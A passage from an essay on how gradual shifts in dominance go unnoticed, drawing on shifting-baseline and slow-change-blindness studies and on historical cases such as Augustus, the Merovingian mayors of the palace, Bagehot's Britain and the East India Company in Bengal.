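Surveys elsewhere show a similar pattern. In *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California*, older fishers reported a larger decline since 1970 than younger ones did, although both were judging the same period. *Fishers' knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea* reports that novices named 2.5 depleted commercial species on average, experienced fishers 3.7 and veterans 5.4. But years of experience explained only about 17% of the variation in these answers, so fishers of the same age must have differed a great deal.

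A clear example of a shifted baseline comes from Arraial do Cabo in Brazil. According to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of the older fishermen who worked with beach nets recognised that people had overfished a certain shark. Beginners also knew there were few of these sharks, but they thought the species was naturally rare there and so saw nothing to explain.

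Some people remember the older baseline. On the island of Sainte-Marie in Madagascar, 93% of the men and all of the women interviewed for *What can be learned from fishers' perceptions for fishery management planning* said there were fewer fish than before. More than half of the men named species that had disappeared, and most people blamed local fishing. They had noticed the decline, though they may still have underestimated it.

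*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used large online questionnaires about ten British bird species and found shifting baselines among the general public. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) reports interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who monitor birds or manage their conservation in England. Those with long experience and those with little gave similar answers about how abundant six species were now and had been at their peak. The sample was small, but the researchers calculated that any effect a larger one revealed would be too small to matter much in practice. The answers were probably similar because people who do this work have bird counts from before their own time, although the study did not test this.

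### How soon unusual weather becomes normal

The fishers' baselines seem to have lasted for decades. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found a much shorter baseline for the weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from people in the United States, made between March 2014 and November 2016. For every county and week, they counted the posts that mentioned weather and compared the temperature with the 1980s average for the same place and time of year. Because some places had drifted further from that average than others, they could test whether people still remarked on unusual temperatures after years of exposure to them.

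When cold seasons were 3°C colder than they had been in the 1980s, people posted more about the weather at first, but after about five years of such cold they no longer did. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. The pattern fits the idea that people judge the weather against a baseline from two to eight years earlier, with the most weight on years two to four.

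The researchers also checked whether the temperatures had stopped bothering people by measuring the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Unusual cold and humid heat made these posts gloomier, and the effect was still there after five to ten years. People had stopped remarking on temperatures that still made them unhappy. Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the false story that a frog will sit in slowly heating water until it dies.

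They then applied the estimated baseline to forty simulations of the American climate up to 2100, assuming very high emissions. The country becomes much hotter than it was in 1981–2010, but the typical year is only slightly warmer than the moving baseline of what people expect, and about a quarter of years are cooler than that baseline. The simple model gives the same result for the Harts' land, but without the ordinary variation in weather.

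The study measures what people remark on, which can differ from what they notice. Someone who has stopped posting about hot summers may still know that summers used to be cooler, but have nothing new to say about it. Moore and colleagues warn that the findings cover only average temperatures, and that people may be slower to get used to floods, wildfires and storms. Still, if people stop talking about a change within five years, those who arrive later are less likely to hear of it, which may partly explain why the young fishers knew so little.

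### Slow change in the laboratory

People can miss a slow change even while looking straight at it. In *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, Frey and Whitney (2026) showed volunteers a cartoon living room in which a large couch gradually changed colour for up to forty seconds. The volunteers knew there would be a question at the end, but not that the couch could change. In one experiment, 198 people picked the couch's current colour from a colour wheel while it was still on the screen. Only 43 said they had noticed a change. After the full forty seconds, the typical answer matched the couch's colour from about 27 seconds earlier.

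The error also grew as the couch's colour changed further. If people's perception ran a fixed number of seconds behind, the error would have stayed about the same. Among those who noticed no change, the chosen colour hardly depended on how far the couch had moved from its starting colour. Frey and Whitney explain this by serial dependence, a tendency to see an object as more like its recent past than it is. It is usually helpful, because real couches rarely change colour but the light in a room often does.

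Unlike the viewers, whose impression of the present stayed too close to the past, the Harts' neighbour sees correctly how much land the family owns now but has lost track of how much it used to own. Both mistakes make the change look smaller. But a visual effect that works over tens of seconds cannot explain why a society would overlook a change that took decades, so these experiments are at most an analogy.

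It may be more relevant that a sudden change broke the illusion. In another version, the couch suddenly turned into a boat of the same colour just as the question appeared. People's colour choices became much more accurate, and 53% reported a change, although some may have meant the boat. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which viewers missed the slow rotation of a scene but noticed the difference when the picture jumped from the last view straight back to the first.

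Ordinary memory rarely lets people compare the present precisely with an earlier stage of a slow change. In experiments by Frey and colleagues, people who missed a slow colour change had a precise memory of the last few moments, but it faded almost at once. They also had a longer-lasting memory, which was too vague to tell one stage of the change from another. A written record or a photograph is both precise and lasting.

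Research on misconduct once seemed to provide a closer parallel to politics. Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009) reported four laboratory studies in which participants had the job of catching cheats. According to the abstract, these participants were less likely to criticise people whose behaviour worsened gradually than people whose behaviour worsened in one abrupt step. If that finding were reliable, it would be the best experimental evidence that people can miss small steps even when their job is to watch for them.

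The paper is not reliable. Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report the source of the data in their joint papers, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four studies. Her co-author Max Bazerman never had access to the raw data. In February 2025 he wrote on the site that a direct replication he took part in, of a representative study from the paper, had not confirmed the original results, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims.

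Some research on small steps does not rest on that paper, but it studies the wrongdoer rather than the people who might notice the wrongdoing. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) examines how people come to excuse their own misconduct as their offences gradually grow, and *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) cites the same line of work for the view that gradual change makes this easier than abrupt change does. That might help explain how an ambitious general justifies each new overreach to himself, but it gives no reason to think that the people around him would fail to notice.

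### Making a slow change visible

If people miss slow changes because they compare the present with the recent past, showing them the distant past should help. The way it is shown also seems to matter. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where residents skate. Half of them saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over eighty years. The others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers made the graphs in pairs so that the lake and temperature records had equally strong trends.

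People rated how much climate change had affected the town on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who saw the lake record gave an average of 7.5, and those who saw the temperatures gave 6.6. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, though they had seen no temperatures. A smaller experiment with records from five real lakes produced a similar gap, 7.8 against 6.7.

Liu and colleagues think that part of the explanation is an illusion. In a further experiment, they asked people whether they could see a point where the pattern clearly broke. The trend was steady throughout, but 73% of those who saw the lake record said yes, against 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who thought they had seen a break also rated the effect of climate change higher. A statistical model for finding the most likely date of a break produced much the same error. Temperatures vary so much from winter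 to winter that a slow rise can look like ordinary variation. A yes-or-no record of whether a lake froze has no small differences to hide the trend, so a lake that usually froze in the first decades and rarely did in the last looks as if something happened in between.

Feelings about skating may also have had some effect. When the researchers replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with "below 29°F" and "above 29°F", the wording made a difference only where the trend was hard to see.

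So a yes-or-no record makes a slow change more striking partly by making it look more sudden than it was. Liu and colleagues recommend showing the ordinary curve next to it where possible. The yes-or-no graph's extra effect over the curve was moderate, about one point on the ten-point scale. In another experiment, both kinds of graph raised people's ratings above those of a group that saw no data, so having the long record at all probably matters more than how it is drawn.

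All the participants looked back over eighty years in about two minutes, which is not how anyone lives through a change. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether a yes-or-no record would work as well on people who received it one year at a time, or whether those people would get used to that too.

### From fish and weather to power

None of this research is about who rules. The best evidence for short baselines comes from studies of the weather, where no group displaces another. When one family takes over a village, the families it pushes aside have good reason to remember how things used to be and to remind everyone else. The ruling family has an equally good reason to insist that nothing has changed. People therefore fight over a political baseline, and it may last longer than a memory of cold winters or disappear sooner, depending on who wins.

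People can also borrow a baseline older than their own lives. Educated Romans did this constantly, which is partly why they complained of decline for a century before 476. Tacitus remarked that few people who had seen the republic were still alive when Augustus died. He was born some forty years after that, but he knew the republic from books. Forgetting is seldom complete in a society with archives, but people have to consult the archives and believe what they find. Living memory can go unused too. The Gulf of California had plenty of old fishers, yet the young ones did not know what the older ones had seen.

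Of the four things a contemporary may recognise, an accurate baseline helps most with the trend. A neighbour who looks up the land register will learn that the Harts have gained 40 points in forty years, but not whether the council can still overrule them. For that she would need a record of every dispute between the council and the family, and of who got their way.

Such a record is a yes-or-no series, like the lake's, and it comes closer to what dominance means than any measure of wealth. The same kind of record could track whether people still overrule the AI systems that advise them. But it covers only the disputes that take place. If the council stops challenging the Harts because it expects to lose, the entries become rarer, and a reader could mistake the gaps for years of agreement.

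## Old offices kept while power moves elsewhere

If the village council gives up challenging the Harts, its meetings can go on as before. The same councillors sit on the same benches, and the warden who chairs them still signs every order. Even a villager who remembers her childhood well may conclude that little has changed, because the village had a warden and a council then too.

### How an office loses its power

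Suppose the warden runs the grain store, collects the dues and hires the night watch. The Harts could take over from him like this:

1. After a bad harvest the store runs short, and the Harts offer to restock and manage it at their own expense. The council gratefully accepts.
2. Their steward does the job well, in the warden's name. He now has the keys, the accounts and the trained staff.
3. When the watch needs money, the Harts pay for that too, and later they take on the dues.
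4. Villagers find out that the steward decides and the warden confirms, so they go to the steward first.
5. The warden can still refuse to sign, but he has nobody to do the work another way, and his own salary now comes from the Harts. He signs.
6. Years later the Harts ask for the title of warden, or never bother.

The Harts become dominant at about the fifth step, when the warden can no longer overrule them or do without them. The village's rules don't change until the sixth step, and the first three steps look like help.

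The Harts lose little by leaving the warden's title alone, and they benefit from people's habit of obeying the warden. Taking the title would give their opponents a grievance and a specific date to point to. The East India Company similarly governed much of India under titles from the Mughal emperor. A new power has a strong reason to claim the old title only when the title provides something it needs and can't get any other way, such as a secure succession.

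Language also lags behind changes in power. In *The Cabinet*, the first chapter of *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot wrote that each generation describes its government in words it learned from its parents and keeps repeating maxims that used to be true.

Four questions help to locate effective power, whatever the titles are:

- Who appoints and dismisses the people who do the work?
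- Who can refuse an order or a proposal and still be in office afterwards?
- Who pays the officials, the soldiers and the office-holder himself?
- Whom will the soldiers obey if two people give them opposite orders?

The answers can point to different people. In fifth-century Italy, Ricimer appointed emperors, but the soldiers could replace any general, as they did Orestes. Refusal is the hardest of the four to judge, because a right that nobody uses may have lapsed or may be held in reserve. In his chapter *The Monarchy*, Bagehot suggested another test: imagine the government without the office and see what would stop working.

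### Augustus and the Roman republic

For more than four centuries the Romans elected two consuls a year, so that no one man could rule them. After Julius Caesar's murder in 44 BC, his heir Octavian fought for power and defeated his last rival, Antony, at Actium in 31 BC. The senate gave him the name Augustus in 27 BC, and he governed until he died in AD 14, with consuls still in office throughout his rule.

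Augustus wrote an account of his career, the *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, which his successor displayed on bronze pillars in Rome. Near the end, Augustus claims to have handed the state back to the senate and people in 28 and 27 BC. After that, he writes, "I excelled all in influence, although I possessed no more official power" than his colleagues in each office. *Reconsidering the Auctoritas of Augustus* (2013) quotes this translation.

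As consul, Augustus had the same formal power as the other consul. But he was consul thirteen times, held the powers of a tribune for more than thirty-six years and commanded most of the legions. Nobody else held all of these powers together. Someone who checked each office separately would have found little out of order.

Historians have usually read the line as Augustus's own theory of his rule, in which he led by influence (*auctoritas*) rather than by office. *Reconsidering the Auctoritas of Augustus* disputes this because no other ancient source repeats the idea. It argues that Augustus probably meant an honour he received in 28 BC, the right to speak first in Senate debates. If so, the line reveals less about his position than people have thought, and it is safer to apply the four tests to what he did.

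Augustus paid and commanded the soldiers. At nineteen he raised a private army with his own money, offering Caesar's veterans 500 denarii each, more than two years' pay. The *Res Gestae* records that the people elected him consul the following year but omits that he had first marched his army on Rome to intimidate the senate, as the notes to the English edition point out. Over his career about 500,000 citizens swore the military oath to him, and he gave land or money to the more than 300,000 who completed their service.

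Augustus could appoint people to posts he had formally left to the senate. Senators normally drew lots for the governorships of provinces such as Cyprus, but an inscription from the period records that Augustus sent a governor there "outside the lot", on his own authority and by decree of the senate.

Augustus sometimes refused an office but still did the job it was offered for. In 22 BC, during a famine, the senate and people offered to make him dictator. He declined, but took charge of the grain supply and, by his own account, ended the shortage within days at his own expense. Three times between 19 and 11 BC they wanted to put him in sole charge of laws and morals, "with the fullest power". He writes that he refused this as contrary to ancestral custom, then used his powers as a tribune to do what the senate wanted. Two later historians, Suetonius and Cassius Dio, report that he did accept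 some such post, so his account of refusing may be partly invented. Dio, writing two centuries afterwards, says Augustus avoided the title of dictator because he already had more power than a dictator and the name would have brought him only jealousy and hatred.

Tacitus writes in *The Annals* that Augustus grew greater "by degrees" and took over the functions of the senate, the magistrates and the laws. When Augustus died in AD 14, "there were magistrates with the same titles". Tacitus also remarks that few people who had seen the republic were still alive. The dates support this, since a man who was eighteen when Caesar started the civil war in 49 BC would have been about eighty when Augustus died.

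Tacitus gives several reasons for the lack of resistance to Augustus, and none of them is the ignorance that a shifted baseline would involve. The boldest men had died in battle or in the mass executions of the civil wars. Surviving nobles gained wealth and promotion by being compliant. The provinces did not mind the change, because they had suffered from greedy officials and feuding politicians under the old system. Tacitus adds that as Augustus lay dying, a few people spoke in vain of the blessings of freedom, but most gossiped about their "future masters", comparing his savage grandson with his arrogant stepson, which shows that they understood who ruled them.

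Tacitus wrote about a century later, however, and no historian could have had a record of such gossip. He had also been consul under the emperors, in AD 97, so he knew from experience how much prestige the office had kept and how little power. Evidence from people who lived under Augustus is thinner, but it points the same way. The poet Ovid, whom Augustus banished in AD 8, wrote from exile that "Caesar is the state". In AD 20 the senators wrote, in a published decree on the trial of a disgraced governor, that the republic could not be in a better state and that they owed this to the favour of the emperor Tiberius. They also directed the army's loyalty towards a family, telling the soldiers to give most weight to those commanders who had been most devoted to "the name of the Caesars".

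Others maintained that the republic still existed. Velleius Paterculus, an officer who had served under Augustus and Tiberius, wrote in about AD 30 that Augustus had restored its ancient form. He may have been flattering the regime, or he may have meant it. The claim would have been reasonable to someone who cared most that the courts sat, the senate met and the civil wars had stopped.

So politically active Romans knew what had happened, which way things were moving and largely what it meant for who ruled. They were less sure that the change was permanent. When officers of the guard murdered the emperor Caligula in AD 41, senators met to discuss restoring the republic, nearly seventy years after Augustus had supposedly restored it. Some of them evidently still believed that the old institutions could govern without an emperor. While they talked, the guard proclaimed Caligula's uncle Claudius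 emperor, and the senate gave in because it had kept the old offices but did not have the soldiers.

### The last Merovingian kings

The Merovingian family ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, from the fifth century. Their chief official was the mayor of the palace, who managed the royal household and later much else. In 751 the mayor Pepin had the last Merovingian king, Childeric III, shaved and sent to a monastery, and became king himself.

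The classic description of these kings comes from Einhard, in *The Life of Charlemagne*, a biography of Pepin's son. In his account the king had nothing left but his title, his long hair and his beard. His job was "to sit on his throne and play the ruler". He gave ambassadors answers that others had taught him or forced on him. He owned one small estate and otherwise lived on whatever allowance the mayor chose to give him. Once a year he rode to the assembly of the people and back in an ox-cart driven by a ploughman.

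Einhard's king fails every test of power. He appoints nobody who matters, cannot refuse, lives on the mayor's money and has no soldiers. Readers should be suspicious of so complete a picture. Einhard was born about twenty years after the deposition and wrote more than sixty years after it, at the court of Pepin's grandson. He says that Charlemagne brought him up and that he owed Charlemagne a debt. His account also suited Pepin's family, because if the kings had held no power for generations, Pepin had taken none from them. Einhard also names the wrong pope, crediting the deposition to Stephen, who took office the year after it.

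According to the Royal Frankish Annals, a chronicle from Charlemagne's court, Pepin sent a bishop and a chaplain to ask Zachary, the pope in 751, whether it was good that the kings of the Franks had no royal power. Zachary replied that it was better to call the man who had the power king than the man who did not, and ordered that Pepin should become king. If the exchange took place, contemporaries described the difference between formal and effective power very clearly. But the annalist wrote about forty years later, for the family that benefited. A chronicle that Pepin's own relatives commissioned, much closer to the event, mentions a mission to the pope but not this question. The historian Rosamond McKitterick has argued that the story is a later justification.

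Modern historians such as Ian Wood and Paul Fouracre think that the kings kept real power much longer than Einhard allows. Some of their evidence comes from court records. In 697 the court of King Childebert III ruled against a son of the mayor then in power, an earlier Pepin, in a dispute over an estate. In about 710 it ruled against another of his sons in a dispute over market tolls. These judgments are not conclusive, since the mayor might have let a son lose to please an influential monastery, but a court that only took orders would have had little reason to embarrass his family twice. An anonymous Frankish chronicler writing in 727 also remembered Childebert as a just and glorious king, which suggests that he had real power.

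On this view, the decisive change came after Childebert's death in 711, and much of it was violent. The mayor's son Charles Martel won a civil war between 715 and 719, in which one Merovingian king fought against him in person. The struggle for power would have been obvious to people who lived through it. Einhard partly created the story of a long, quiet decline, and later readers who marvelled that nobody had noticed it were relying on the winners' account.

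The Franks also provided a real case of Bagehot's test, which is to imagine the government without the office. When King Theuderic IV died in 737, Charles Martel did not replace him and governed without a king for the last four years of his own life. The kingdom continued to function, and scribes dated documents by the years since Theuderic's death. In 739, when the Lombards were threatening Rome, Pope Gregory III wrote to Charles for help, addressing him as something like "under-king".

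But in 743, when rebellions broke out, Charles's sons put another Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne. The title evidently still had some value, perhaps because nobles who resented the mayors would more readily obey a king. The family also had reason to be careful, because in the 650s one of its ancestors, the mayor Grimoald, had put his own son on a Frankish throne and was killed for it. The family then waited almost a century before trying again, this time with the Church's approval.

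Frankish nobles, bishops and popes all dealt with the mayors directly, so by the 730s they must have known who governed. Peasants left no record of who they believed governed. Those who attended the assembly would have seen the king sitting in the highest place, as kings had always done.

### Britain in the 1860s

Tacitus and Einhard looked back at changes that were complete before they were born, but Bagehot described one that was still going on around him. In *The Cabinet* he divides the British constitution into two parts. The "dignified" parts, above all the monarchy, win people's loyalty. The "efficient" parts do the governing, and the chief of them is the Cabinet, a committee of ministers whom Parliament in effect selects. By his account, the two gave very different answers to the question of who ruled:

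| Question | In form | In practice, according to Bagehot |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the prime minister? | The Queen | The majority party in the House of Commons, unless it is divided over its leader |
| Who can refuse a bill that both Houses have passed? | The Queen | Nobody; she "must sign her own death-warrant" if they send it to her |
| Who can dissolve Parliament? | The Queen | The Cabinet, though with some doubt about rare cases |
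| Who appoints army officers? | The Queen, who signs their commissions | Others; her signature is clerical work, thousands of commissions behind |

The last monarch to refuse a bill was Queen Anne, in 1708. For some decades afterwards, kings may not have needed the veto, because they could often stop bills they disliked by using patronage to buy votes in Parliament. Nobody could have named the year in which the veto stopped being a real threat. Bagehot found about a hundred royal powers in the old law books that hovered, as he put it, between reality and disuse. When Queen Victoria tried to create peers for life, the House of Lords told her that she had once had that power but had lost it by not using it.

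The power to choose ministers moved just as slowly. Under Robert Walpole, in the early eighteenth century, Parliament largely settled policy, but the king still chose his ministers, and Walpole had to guard against intrigues at court. Bagehot thought that George III himself was the government during the American War of Independence, and that his prime minister, Lord North, carried on a war he hated. In 1811, when the Prince of Wales became regent for his insane father, everyone expected him to dismiss the government in the middle of a war with Napoleon and bring in his old friends. He kept the government, but *Its History, and the Effects of That History*, Bagehot's last chapter, treats the expectation as proof of how recent the supremacy of Parliament was.

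Even well-informed people could therefore badly misjudge who held power. The men who wrote the American constitution in 1787 studied the British one closely, concluded that the king ran the government, and created an elected president to do his job. Bagehot says in *The Monarchy* that they failed to see that the prime minister was the principal executive. He also excuses them, since the king they had fought against really had been in charge. They understood the situation of the 1770s but did not see that power was moving from the king to the prime minister.

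Bagehot may have described the Crown's loss of power slightly before it was complete. He admitted that courtiers in his own day, as in George III's, believed the Crown did more than it seemed to, and Victoria's letters, published after her death, showed that she had interfered a good deal. But in 1880, as he would have predicted, she could not choose a prime minister against the wishes of a united party. She detested William Gladstone, whose Liberal Party had just won an election, and invited another Liberal leader, Lord Hartington, to form a government. Hartington told her that only Gladstone could do it, and within days she had to appoint Gladstone.

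Bagehot wrote that the monarchy "acts as a disguise" that allows the country's real rulers to change "without heedless people knowing it". He believed that the better educated had come to understand parliamentary government, while most people looked only to the Queen. In Greek cities everyone had seen the move from kings to republics, but he thought England had to "keep the ancient show while we secretly interpolate the new reality". As an example, he wrote in a note that a London cabman asked to drive to Downing Street, where the government had its offices, would most likely never have heard of it.

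This is weak evidence about the public. Bagehot surveyed nobody, and he was a snob. He advised readers who doubted the ignorance of the masses to try out their ideas on the housemaid. Nearly all London cabmen must have known Downing Street. Many working people had followed politics closely enough to sign the petitions of the 1830s and 1840s for the right to vote. They addressed those petitions to the House of Commons, so they seem to have known where power lay.

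Bagehot's account of his own class is more trustworthy. He printed the secret in a magazine and then in a book, and nothing happened. Anyone who cared to read about it could learn who ruled, although some facts about British government really were secret, since the Cabinet kept no minutes and discouraged even private notes. Bagehot still wanted who ruled to stay obscure, because he thought people would obey a queen more readily than a committee.

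Bagehot also saw that those who gain power may be slow to realise it. The Reform Act of 1867 gave many working men in towns the vote. In his *Introduction to the Second Edition*, he observed that one election had not been enough to teach these new voters that they had any power, let alone to show how they would use it. A new constitution has its full effect, he argued, only when neither the politicians nor the people have grown up under the old one. If so, the people best able to compare the two systems are gone before the new one has its full effect.

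### Insiders and the public

Unchanged offices can hide a shift of dominance from the wider public while insiders understand it well. The evidence that insiders understood is much stronger than the evidence that the public did not. Senators, Frankish nobles and Victorian politicians had to know whom to approach to achieve anything. Only Bagehot directly describes a public that didn't know who held power, and he probably exaggerated. In Rome, the old titles seem mainly to have made a known shift in power easier to accept. A senator could serve as consul, as his grandfather had, without having to declare himself the subject of a king.

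Insiders are poor informants, though, because many of them gain from the arrangement. Augustus promoted cooperative nobles, and Einhard owed his career to the new dynasty. An outsider can instead learn who governs by watching where people take their requests. In 739 the pope appealed to Charles Martel for help. Villagers who take a dispute to the Harts' steward instead of the warden show that the Harts govern, even if every one of them would still name the warden when asked.

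## Servants, soldiers and contractors who became rulers

The Harts' steward at first helped the warden and eventually governed for him. Ricimer and the Frankish mayors of the palace also began as servants of the rulers they came to control. Each was a delegate, meaning a person, body or machine that does a job on behalf of a principal, the party that hands over the job.

A delegate who does a job every day gets better at it and learns things nobody else knows, while the principal forgets how to do it. Others who could have done the job move into different work. If the job is collecting taxes or commanding soldiers, the delegate may eventually be able to cover their own costs and resist dismissal. The delegate can then choose who fills other posts, perhaps including the principal's.

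### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties and not to either of them alone. B depends on A more if B badly wants something that A controls, and less if B can easily get it elsewhere, counting the cost of doing so. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

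*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A)

The same holds in the other direction, so both parties usually have some power. The one that depends less has the advantage.

Suppose a village hires a captain to guard it against raiders. The villagers reckon his protection is worth 100 silver coins a year to them after his pay. Guarding themselves would be worth 90, so they depend on him for 10 coins. He earns 50 coins a year and could earn 40 elsewhere, so he also depends on them for 10. After ten quiet years, the village's young men have never trained, its spears have rusted and only the captain knows which paths the raiders use. Other villages have heard of him and would now pay him a little more than 40.

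| | Year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the captain's protection | 100 | 100 |
| Worth of the village guarding itself | 90 | 20 |
| **Village's dependence on the captain** | **10** | **80** |
| Captain's pay | 50 | 50 |
| What he could earn elsewhere | 40 | 45 |
| **Captain's dependence on the village** | **10** | **5** |

The captain could now insist on anything that costs the village up to 80 coins a year, and the village would still be better off agreeing. Yet his pay, his duties and his title are what they were in year 1. (Emerson says only which way dependence moves and leaves the exact function to be measured. Subtraction is just a simple choice.)

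Emerson points out that this kind of power is a potential. It shows only when one party demands something the other doesn't want to give. If the captain demands nothing for another ten years, the villagers will have no occasion to learn that they can't refuse him.

Emerson illustrates a gradual reversal with a thought experiment about two children who have only each other to play with. A third child moves in and befriends one of them, who then needs the other less. Emerson predicts that the child with the new friend will slowly come to dominate the old playmate, without any of them necessarily "understanding" what is going on. Their ignorance doesn't last, however. The weaker child keeps giving in and comes to feel dependent, and the stronger one notices how often the other says yes.

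The weaker party can restore the balance by wanting less, by finding another supplier, by joining with others so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to, or by offering something the stronger party values and that is easy to give, such as honours. It can also change its own values until obeying hurts less. Emerson calls this cost reduction, and it doesn't change the imbalance. Villagers who come to believe that captains ought to sit on the council will feel better about the captain while still depending on him as much as before.

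### The East India Company in Bengal

In the early eighteenth century Bengal was a rich province of the Mughal Empire. Its governor, the nawab, ruled almost independently in the emperor's name. The East India Company, a London trading company with a royal charter, had a fort and warehouses there and needed the nawab's permission to trade.

In 1756 the nawab Siraj-ud-Daula captured Calcutta, the East India Company's main settlement in Bengal, and Robert Clive retook it with troops from Madras. Several powerful men at the nawab's court, including his general Mir Jafar and the bankers of the Jagat Seth family, wanted to remove Siraj and made a secret agreement with the Company. At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar kept much of the nawab's army out of the fighting. Mir Jafar then became nawab. Siraj's grandfather had taken Bengal by force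 in 1740 with the same bankers' support, and the plotters of 1757 probably thought of the Company as hired help for another such coup.

At first the Company and its officers took their reward in money. In 1759 Mir Jafar granted Clive £27,000 a year for defending Bengal against the emperor's son. According to British Online Archives' *Jagir papers, 1758-1767*, the grant came out of the land revenue that the Company paid the nawab for the district around Calcutta. The Company therefore owed it to its own commander, and Clive and the directors in London quarrelled about it for years.

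Mir Jafar could not pay everything he had promised. In 1760 East India Company officials replaced him as nawab of Bengal with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who covered the debt by giving the Company the revenues of three districts. This mattered more than another large payment because a nawab could stop sending cash more easily than he could take back a district from an army that lived on its taxes. Most of the soldiers in that army were Indian, so Bengal was supplying the Company with both men and money.

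Mir Qasim evidently saw the danger. He moved his capital further from Calcutta, hired European officers and trained a new army. He also quarrelled with the Company's servants, who claimed the right to trade privately without paying duties. War broke out in 1763 and he lost. According to Wheeler's *Early Records of British India* (1878), he had about 150 English prisoners killed at Patna and fled to the neighbouring state of Awadh. Awadh's ruler, Shuja-ud-Daula, took up arms with the emperor Shah Alam on his side, and the Company's army defeated them at Buxar in October 1764.

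Meanwhile the Company had put Mir Jafar back on the throne. *Indian Records* (1870), a collection of the treaties between the British and the nawabs, lists a promissory note he signed in September 1764 for the army's expenses. He died the next February. The council in Calcutta hurried to install his son, who was about twenty, before Clive could return from England. Its members shared more than £200,000 in presents for doing so. Clive was angry about the presents and because he had wanted the throne to go to Mir Jafar's six-year-old grandson.

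In August 1765 Clive obtained from the emperor the diwani of Bengal, the right to collect the province's revenue. The Mughals had traditionally kept this right separate from the nawab's responsibility for defence and justice. By Wheeler's figures, the Company agreed to pay the emperor 2.6 million rupees a year and the nawab 5.3 million, together a little under £1 million, and expected to collect £3 million or £4 million. The nawab had to disband his army.

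Until then, the Company had also depended on the nawab. Clive's committee in Calcutta told the directors that the means of supporting the Company's troops had "depended upon his pleasure", and that he had paid slowly and incompletely. The diwani ended this dependence in 1765, and the Company then needed little from the nawab except his name. He now relied on the Company for his income and safety.

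For the next seven years Bengal had a double government. Indian officials kept collecting taxes and judging cases under the nawab's deputy, and the Company took the surplus. The directors preferred this arrangement, writing that their experience in Burdwan, one of the three districts the Company gained in 1760, had convinced them how unfit an Englishman was to collect revenue. In 1769 and 1770 a famine killed a large part of the population, perhaps millions, while tax collection continued.

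In 1772 the new governor, Warren Hastings, openly took over revenue collection and moved the treasury from the nawab's capital to Calcutta. The nawab kept his authority over criminal justice until 1790, and the Company struck coins in the Mughal emperor's name until 1835. The nawab of 1870 still had his title. *Indian Records* is dedicated to him, and its title page carries the biblical motto "Render unto Caesar the things which are Caesar's".

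### What people wrote at the time

Watts called the plot he had helped arrange as a Company agent a "revolution" in his *Memoirs of the Revolution in Bengal, Anno Dom. 1757*. In the eighteenth century the word could mean just a change of ruler, so his title doesn't show that he thought the Company now governed Bengal.

Clive's committee described the change clearly in its letters of September 1765 and January 1766 to the Company's directors, which Wheeler prints. It wrote that the Company had been "forced to go on, step by step", and that divided power had not worked, so "all must belong either to the Company or to the Nawab". No future nawab, it added, would have "power or riches sufficient to attempt your overthrow". The committee had a motive to reassure its employers, but within fifteen months of Buxar it had described everything a contemporary could notice about the change, including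 that it was irreversible.

The forms of 1765 were meant to mislead the public. Wheeler, himself a British official in India, calls them "only a veil to conceal the real transfer of power". Educated Indians could see through it. The fullest account by one of them is a Persian history that Ghulam Husain Khan Tabatabai finished in 1781. Its English translation, *The Seir Mutaqherin*, calls him Seid-Gholam-Hossein-Khan. His family had held high posts under the nawabs, and he had carried messages between the nawabs and the English, working for each side at different times. He calls the English "the new conquerors" and writes of rulers "of their own appointing". He remarked that the diwani, so great a matter, had taken less time to settle than the sale of a donkey.

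Ghulam Husain also describes how Indians helped the English build their power. After Buxar, an official named Shitab Rai organised the government of Awadh for the English, who took many of Mir Qasim's old commanders into their service and posted them around the country. Ghulam Husain writes with admiration that Shitab Rai did much to undermine a dynasty that had ruled there for almost fifty years, and considers him superior to all the eminent men of India at the time. For men like these, working for the English was a career, much as working for the nawab had been.

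The peace that Shitab Rai negotiated for Awadh in 1765 must have seemed generous. Shuja-ud-Daula got most of his country back for five million rupees, part of which his wife raised by giving up her jewels, even her nose ring. An English agent would live at his court "without power to meddle", and either side could call on the other's troops if it paid for them. Over the following decades, the rulers of Awadh paid for more and more Company troops. In 1801 one of them had to cede about half his territory in place of the payments, and in 1856 the Company annexed the rest. The clause about paying for troops made this possible, but nobody could have predicted it from the treaty.

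Banglapedia's *Siyar-ul-Mutakhkherin* describes Ghulam Husain as a time-server with a consistent bias towards the English, who wrote when their rule was already secure. He was one of the members of the old administrative elite who, according to Fisher (2001) in *Representations of India, the English East India Company, and Self*, wrote about the "revolution" partly to persuade the British to employ them. Kaicker (2025), in *From Eternity to Apocalypse*, studies a history of this kind that a Company officer commissioned in 1782. Their motive makes these writers poor judges of whether British rule was good, but they are still rather good witnesses to who ruled, because they were looking for work and knew who could give it to them.

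### Absence of mind

In 1883 the historian J. R. Seeley wrote that the British seemed to have conquered and peopled half the world "in a fit of absence of mind". He was complaining that his countrymen thought too little about their empire, but he also believed they had acquired India unintentionally.

Robert Clive described his scheme for governing Bengal to the politician William Pitt years before he carried it out. The East India Company's directors in London acted less deliberately. A letter from India took around six months to reach them, so they mostly approved or condemned things that had already happened, and they wanted dividends more than provinces.

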